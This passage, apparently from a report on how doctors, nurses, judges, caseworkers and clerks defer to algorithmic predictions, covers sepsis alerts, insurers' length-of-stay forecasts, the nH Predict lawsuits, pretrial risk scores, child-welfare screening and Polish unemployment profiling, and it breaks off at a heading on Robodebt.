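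At Duke, nurses trusted the sepsis model more than doctors did. The project team had given the nurses data on its successes, while several doctors were still asking for feedback on the cases they had missed. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, he got a call an hour later. Such a call tells a doctor little if his own suspicion prompted it. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to phone, which shortened the early warning. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled sepsis out.

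Even doctors who distrusted an alert said it led them to watch the patient more closely or order tests sooner. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped design the programme, so the interviews may be too favourable. The interviews also cannot show whether patients did better.

### A tool that staff treat as a junior assistant

Professionals may welcome a tool more readily when it does work they find tedious and leaves the final decision to them. Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour on up to a hundred CT slices so that they can plan a beam that spares those organs. AI tools now draw the first version. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues interviewed 32 oncologists, radiographers and other staff at five English cancer centres, and all of them saw benefits. One scientist said that outlining by hand took 30 minutes to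 two hours per patient, while the AI took five or ten minutes.

The staff described the AI as a rather stupid assistant. When patients lay face down, one tool mixed up left and right and drew the top of the thigh bone outside the body. Trained staff can see such an error by comparing the outline with the scan, so they do not have to guess how the AI reached its result, as the paediatric radiologists did. An oncologist still approves every outline, whether a colleague or the software drew it. Baeza and colleagues call this arrangement a "partial discard", because staff hand over the dull first draft but keep control of the task. The AI did not threaten their jurisdiction. One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps!"

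AI in a subordinate role can still have a lot of influence. The same oncologist estimated that about three-quarters of the AI's work needed no changes. If that is right, the software determines most of the outlines. Baeza and colleagues relied on what staff said about their own checking rather than measuring it. An outline that is a few millimetres out is harder to spot than an obvious error such as a thigh bone outside the body. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested could also see the image for themselves, and they still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate.

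### Alerts that doctors click away

Doctors have long had software that checks their drug orders and warns them of problems such as allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs. Most of these programs follow simple rules, and doctors usually ignore their warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

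A high override rate can be a sensible response to bad alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked 382 medication alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share of all alerts is probably higher.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, which may lead doctors to miss the alerts that matter. At the medical centre with 48 alerts per admission, a doctor who dismissed them all would have been right about 44 times and missed about four warnings worth reading.

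### The Epic sepsis model

A poor tool can spread widely if it comes with software hospitals already have. Epic Systems sells electronic records to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

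In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one flag in eight was correct. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

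Researchers summarise such a model's accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated onset from when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Other hospitals' results for this version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

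Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site, but false alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed it within 12 hours.

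In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. Hospitals also had reasons to use this model whether or not it was accurate, because they were under pressure to improve their sepsis scores and it was already available in their record system.

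### Nurses who doubted the alert

Nurses may need permission to dismiss a sepsis alert that a doctor can usually dismiss alone. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, and the nurse in charge told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure.

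The doctor acted on the concern Hart had already raised. Medicare's sepsis measure now accepts a smaller dose of fluid if a doctor records the reason, but a nurse cannot make that exception herself.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had even less room to object. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays the account she gave the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023. She believed the algorithm had failed to take a patient's leukaemia into account when it flagged him for sepsis, but she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

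Some policies require a nurse to check every alert, even if she need not act on it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Bedside staff had to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were in danger. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams, and Hart's hospital said that AI supports but does not supersede its staff's judgement. Neither statement makes clear whether a nurse needs a doctor or senior nurse to agree before she declines to act on an alert.

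These are individual accounts chosen by journalists, and Beebe was also a union representative. They show that nurses can be pressured to follow alerts they doubt, but not how often this happens. Hospitals also don't always keep tools that nurses dislike. UC Davis tried a wearable sensor called BioButton, and Beebe and her colleagues criticised its vague alerts. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

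Software can also give nurses' judgement more weight. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes a model that uses the way nurses document care to predict which patients are getting worse. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial, and Gleason says it reduced deaths. A model like this may alert a doctor to a nurse's worry without the nurse having to make a difficult phone call.

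### When a suggestion becomes the default

A suggestion becomes the default when professionals have to do extra work or take a personal risk to depart from it. Hospitals differed greatly in what they asked of people who disagreed with a suggestion.

| Output | Who saw it first | What rejecting it involved | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Prescribing doctor | A click, sometimes with a reason | Doctor overrode it |
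| Bone age at Urbanside | Radiologist | Changing a figure in the draft report | Radiologist kept her own estimate |
| Organ outlines in radiotherapy | Radiotherapy staff | Redrawing the outline by hand | Staff kept most outlines |
| Sepsis Watch score | Nurse | A doctor saying no by phone | Doctor decided |
| Sepsis alert at UC Davis (one case) | Nurse | A doctor's approval, with a risk of discipline | Nurse followed the protocol |

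The AI's answer did not become the default just because it was there first. The software had filled in the bone age and drawn the organ outlines before anyone started work, but usually only the outlines were kept. The radiologist had already formed her own view of the child's bone age, which took one quick comparison. The radiotherapy staff had drawn nothing, so rejecting the AI's outlines could mean up to two hours of work. They also had less reason to reject the outlines because most were good.

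Rank matters most when the person who sees the output cannot reject it. At Duke, the nurse was not expected to act on the score until a doctor had agreed, whereas at UC Davis the protocol applied unless a doctor intervened. If nobody reached the doctor, a doubtful alert would lead to no treatment at Duke and to a blood test at UC Davis. Either result could harm a patient, depending on whether the alert was right.

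Many hospitals log overrides, and what they do with the log also affects how freely staff disagree. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. It advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides, response times, later harm to patients and differences between roles, rather than rely on a single override rate.

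Reviewing an alert can reveal faults in the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, not to the reason for admission. Nurses also could not make the request from the alert.

The details of a log can also help explain a high override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings. Of those 882 overrides, 845 were for patients with a record of taking such a drug before, while clinicians overrode only 4% of the warnings for patients without such a record.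 Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again, and a reviewer can check that judgement.

A hospital that reviews only its overrides will miss the bad advice that staff follow. Researchers checked 382 medication alerts against patients' records and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382, so at least 154 irrelevant alerts would not have appeared in a log of overrides.

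## How insurers and managers turn predictions into limits

A doctor who disagrees with an alert can often dismiss it or argue with a colleague. She has less say when an insurer adopts a forecast as its target, because the insurer can stop paying for the care regardless of what she writes in the chart.

A forecast that is accurate on average can still do harm when it is used as a limit. Suppose software predicts that each of 100 similar patients will need 20 days in a nursing home. Half will be ready to leave after 12 days and half after 28, so the average is 20. If the insurer stops paying at day 20, the first group still goes home on day 12, but the second loses eight days of care, and the average stay falls to 16 days. If the software is then retrained on those stays, it will predict 16 days for the next patients.

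### The nH Predict forecast

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care the member uses. Federal inspectors are concerned that this may encourage insurers to refuse care, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Nursing homes that charge by the day earn more when patients stay longer, so both sides have a financial interest in when a patient leaves.

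Several Medicare Advantage insurers have used nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) recounts patients' allegations that the tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients. The tool's database covers about six million people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

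According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, amount of therapy, likely physical improvement, risk of returning to hospital and need for help afterwards. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stays. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who the company says decide without relying on nH Predict.

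Even by the company's account, coordinators use the forecast to help set the date of the next review. At each review, someone asks whether the patient should leave, and coverage can end. A patient with a forecast of 14 days may therefore face a review a week earlier than one with a forecast of 21.

The news outlet STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that the goal was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

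A goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast makes sense only as an average over many patients, because 1 per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the forecasts are right on average, a coordinator can meet the goal and let one patient stay ten extra days only if other patients leave a total of ten days early. The forecasts then have practical authority over her even if she doubts each one.

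### What the patients allege

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and that only physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient.

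In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth honoured its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients could therefore win without proving that they needed more care or that the forecasts were inaccurate.

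In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much it expected to save by buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the source code. The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise cannot be attributed to nH Predict's forecasts alone, because naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures.

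The case has not yet gone to trial. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the patients' deadline for naming experts by a month and asked both sides to propose other new dates.

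The court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth is using this defence against the argument, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review.

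Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The patients allege that Humana disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict, and that when a patient wins an appeal, Humana asks for new records and issues another denial. In August 2025 the court let part of the case proceed, assuming for that decision that the allegations were true but not ruling on whether they are. The *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 2026) gives the patients until 15 October 2026 to file their class motion and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

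### Why reversals on appeal are weak evidence

The "90% error rate" that many accounts of the Minnesota case give for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to the complaint. The complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, which would provide almost no evidence about whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

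If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of appeals they win, then *a* × *r* of all denials end in a reversal. Treating every reversal as an error and every failed appeal as a correct denial, the true error rate lies somewhere between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

Given the complaint's figures, the share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 90%. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, and they may have strong cases too.

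The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has better figures. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which together covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). Healthcare Dive gives the corresponding figures for two other kinds of care. The last column is the product of the two before it.

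| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | About a third | 43% | About 14% |
| Long-term care hospital | About a third | 36% | About 12% |

The appeal success rates differ widely, but the share of all denials that ended in a reversal is similar. Perhaps only patients with the clearest cases appealed nursing-facility denials, while patients with more doubtful cases appealed the other two kinds. The 17% is still serious, because insurers reversed at least one in six of all nursing-facility denials after someone objected.

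NaviHealth reviewed half of the requests for nursing-facility admission. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures do not measure the performance of nH Predict, because they cover admissions rather than stays cut short, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023.

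### Rules for coverage algorithms

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. In guidance that February, Medicare said an insurer may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end her care on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

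California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied to state-regulated insurers since January 2025. Their software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about a group. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have protected a patient in Lokken's position.

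Other states have passed similar laws. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system for any part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each medical-necessity denial. Nebraska bars insurers from basing such a denial solely on AI, and Maryland's rules resemble California's.

These laws govern who decides about a patient and on what evidence. They do not stop an insurer from comparing the average length of stay of its staff's patients with a forecast, and the reported 1% goal would take effect through that comparison. A physician's signature may also add little scrutiny. Patients suing the insurer Cigna over a system called PxDx allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked a California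 court to let them sue on behalf of three million members.

It will be hard to tell from public data whether the rules work. Insurers in most federal programmes had to publish their approval and denial rates for the first time by 31 March 2026. But KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that insurers report one combined figure for all medical services, which could hide an unusually high number of nursing-home denials.

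### The case for limits, and Medicare's own pilot

Insurers have legitimate reasons to review care before paying for it. Some treatment is useless or harmful, and doctors and nursing homes often earn more by providing more care. Medicare called such review an important way to "reduce inappropriate utilization", in a passage UnitedHealth quotes. An early forecast can also help patients, because a coordinator who knows roughly when someone will go home can arrange home care and safety equipment in time.

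Consistency is another good reason to use software. The 19 insurers in the inspector general's review denied between 0.4% and 23% of nursing-facility requests. Their patients may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that wide. Software could help reviewers apply the same sound criteria and treat similar patients more alike.

Traditional Medicare had mostly paid for care without requiring approval first. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to assess requests for selected services, and a licensed clinician must sign off on each denial.

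In Texas, the companies approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. Some of these may have lacked only a document, and Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cautions that the data cover a short period in one state. The data also do not separate the AI's recommendations from the clinicians' decisions, so they do not show how often clinicians overruled the software.

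EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Another company, Innovaccer, told Medicare a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approval of urgent requests went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20 days, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office.

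The companies earn money from spending they avert, so they profit from a denial unless someone overturns it on appeal. Poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%. A doctor can resubmit a denied request, but according to DLA Piper (2026), she can appeal only after she has treated the patient and submitted a claim, which means risking that Medicare will never pay her. Many doctors will not take that risk, and the companies keep their fees for wrong denials that nobody appeals.

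WISeR reduces the burden on doctors with good records. Virtix Health, one of the companies, announced in *WISeR Model* (2026) that doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% would be exempt for a year. The savings are likely to be modest, though. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes, used to treat wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on the selected services. Rising prices drove much of the growth in that spending, and refusing unnecessary treatments does not lower the price of the rest.

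### Targets and scores for professionals

An employer can turn a forecast of how fast its staff will work into a time limit. At the radiotherapy centres that Baeza and colleagues studied, AI outlined organs much faster than staff could by hand. Suppose checking an outline takes ten minutes and one outline in four needs another 40 minutes of correction, for an average of 20 minutes per patient. If a manager who has heard only about the quick cases allows 15 minutes, staff can keep up only by deferring to the software, either checking less carefully or leaving some errors alone, even though nobody has told them to.

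It is unclear how many hospitals set targets this way. Medicare assumes that doctors in general get faster with experience and better technology, so for 2026 it cut the part of the fee that pays for a doctor's work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time. A doctor who has not become faster must do about 2.6% more of that work to earn the same amount from it. Law firms could make a similar mistake if they raised targets simply because their lawyers use AI. In Bloomberg Law's survey, efficiency gains lagged behind AI use.

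Some employers also use software to score the professionals themselves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic performance appraisal intensity in hospitals*, studied this practice in three steps, mainly in China. They first asked 240 people with medical work or training to imagine working at a hospital. In one version, software tracked each employee's output, efficiency and patient ratings, and its monthly scores and rankings informed pay and promotion. In the other, department heads appraised staff and the software only kept records. On a seven-point scale of professional autonomy, people who imagined being scored by software averaged 3.43, while those who imagined being appraised by department heads averaged 4.54.

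Because people were randomly assigned a version to read, the difference in the descriptions very probably caused the difference in the answers. But the first description gave software more influence and also gave supervisors less, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes people minded. It also measured only reactions to an imagined hospital.

Yang and colleagues then surveyed staff in real hospitals. Among 287 professionals, each additional point of algorithmic appraisal on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.13 points less autonomy, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among another 273, the difference was 0.19 points and statistically significant. The two estimates are close, so the surveys probably do not conflict, but the association is weak in both. Hospitals that rely heavily on scores may also set harsher targets, which could themselves reduce autonomy,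 and the researchers did not measure that pressure.

Staff who understood how the scoring worked reported more autonomy, but understanding it did not reliably weaken the link between heavy scoring and lower autonomy. Staff may therefore still feel constrained by a formula that their hospital publishes. Scores can also protect staff from a supervisor's favouritism, though the surveys did not test this. Yang and colleagues did not observe any decisions about patients, so their results cannot show whether a doctor whose pay depends on a score becomes more likely to follow a machine's advice.

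## Deference among judges, caseworkers and lawyers

No manager can cut a judge's pay for ignoring a score, whereas a hospital can tie a doctor's pay to one. When Kentucky began advising its judges to release most defendants without money bail, the judges still required it in about half of the cases where they were advised not to. Clerks in Polish job centres could also reject a program's assessment of an unemployed person, but they did so in only about 1 in 170 cases, even though many of the centres considered the program useless.

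### A pretrial risk score in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant may be released before trial. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Kentucky has used such scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

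Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the risk assessment that Kentucky used from March 2011, a checklist rather than a complex model. A court officer interviewed the defendant and added points for factors such as a past missed court date or another pending case. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points, so defendants with 6 and 13 points were both reported as moderate risk. The judge decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

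In June 2011, a new state law required judges to consider the risk score. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. This recommendation covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously waived money bail in only 32%. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Judges complied only in part. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the share of defendants released without money bail quickly rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, to about half. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found a rise of 13 points among all defendants, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 points, rather than 4, if judges had always complied.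 Some defendants released without money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

Judges already heard the risk levels before the law changed, so Albright could separate the effect of the score from the effect of advice on how to use it. The advice contained no new information, so it should have changed nothing if it influenced judges only by informing them about risk. Albright's 2025 version of the paper compares low- and moderate-risk cases, which came with the new advice, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first group relative to the second. Some of that rise came from judges who began considering the scores only when the law required it. After accounting for these judges, Albright estimates that the advice itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

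A further check used people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 points, even though any judge could already see that they were low risk. Albright argues that the advice protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the advice can blame the legislature. In Milwaukee, by contrast, after a man released on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

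Kentucky's judges may also have complied because they thought they ought to respect a law, whether or not it protected them. The two motives are hard to separate in Albright's data. Either way, the legislature, rather than the checklist's accuracy, gave the advice a practical authority that the score alone had lacked.

Black defendants benefited less from the state's advice than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. Albright suggests that these judges expected less political cover from following it. A 2019 study described by The Intercept also found that judges overrode moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Because judges followed the same advice unevenly, the racial gap in bail decisions grew.

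Judges elsewhere differ just as widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that 15% of judges followed advice to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often gave the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. Some disagreements between judges and tools are about values rather than risk. In Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient towards young offenders, whom the scores rate as high risk. Judges there have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a more accurate forecast of reoffending would not change that.

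### How court staff work around a score

Judges and court staff can also weaken a tool without openly overriding it. In *Algorithms in practice*, the sociologist Angèle Christin (2017) compares American criminal courts with web newsrooms, which track clicks on each story. She reports a gap in both places between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what they did. Staff limited the tools' effect on daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or criticising them openly.

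Sarah Brayne and Christin later found similar resistance among police officers and legal professionals, who feared losing skills and facing closer surveillance by managers. Some obscured the data the tools depended on. Brayne and Christin concluded that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. For example, a probation officer who doubts a score may be able to change an answer on the questionnaire used to calculate it. The judge then sees an ordinary score, and nobody records an override.

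These findings come from observation and interviews, so they show that staff worked around the tools but not how often. They also make override rates harder to interpret, because a court with few recorded overrides may have staff who trust the tool or staff who have learned to get the score they want.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on the child abuse and neglect hotline decide for each call whether to send someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of earlier welfare contacts, criminal cases and behavioural health. It predicts how likely each child is to enter care outside the home and how likely the hotline is to receive another call about that child. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either prediction gives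 for any child in the case. If any child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but staff can decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

For part of this time, the tool displayed wrong scores because some database queries returned zeros by mistake. A family with a long record could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county adopted the tool. They left out reports of bodily injury and sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

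Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score made them mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But staff often departed from what the screen displayed:

| Reports after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
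| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever the displayed placement score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, staff departed from them noticeably more often only at the top of the scale.

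The investigations suggest that these decisions were sound. When staff investigated a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, the county offered services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other reports in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as staff identifying the tool's mistakes, but staff could have done the same without suspecting a mistake. They had the call itself and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct. If they based most decisions on that evidence and gave the score only some weight, they would disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that staff had not discovered it.

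Deference of any kind does not easily explain one result. If staff investigated about 70% of the truly high-risk reports whatever score they saw, then even a low score left them investigating such reports more often than before the tool arrived. Perhaps its arrival led them to read the records more carefully. The doctors in Leeds also improved during a trial that made them collect data more systematically.

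The study has limits. Most of the scoring errors were small, the researchers could not vary the conditions, and the correct score is only a prediction. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at reading the raw records, but they cannot tell from their data.

The tool also had little effect on racial disparities. After staff began using it, they investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. In a later study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if staff had followed the Allegheny tool alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points, and that staff reduced this gap to 9 points. In Kentucky, by contrast, the judges' departures widened the racial gap.

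### Why Polish clerks almost never changed a profile

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups by computer. The program used the answers to 24 questions. Eight, such as age, sex and education, came from the job centre's records, and a clerk added the other 16 in an interview. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help. The third group, meant for those furthest from finding work, held about a third of the unemployed, and most of them got no offer of support.

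Officially, the program only advised the clerk, who could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about half of the clerks had done so at least once, but changes affected only 0.58% of all profiles. A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification. A message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could check her reasons.

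The clerk also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per clerk, and ministry figures from that December put the average interview at 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate, along with fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The clerks complied with the program but had little trust in it, so it had strong practical authority over them and little epistemic authority. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

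The override rate also leaves out many of the clerks' decisions. Clerks asked the unemployed person open questions, then chose answers from a fixed list that the person was not allowed to see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" if he lacked only an address, and as poor self-presentation if he was dirty. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third group whatever the score. As in the courts Christin studied, staff used their discretion before the computer produced a result, when nobody had to justify it.

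Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, attribute the clerks' reluctance to government policy, the way job centres were run, and these workarounds. *How context matters* (2025) also includes technology and professionalism among the influences on how well Polish staff could oversee the program. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations of individual users. That criticism applies to most of the experiments on doctors, which gave everyone the same screen and rules for disagreeing.

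Unemployed people could not appeal their profiles. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the program used, and the government decided to abolish the program by December 2019.

### Robodebt

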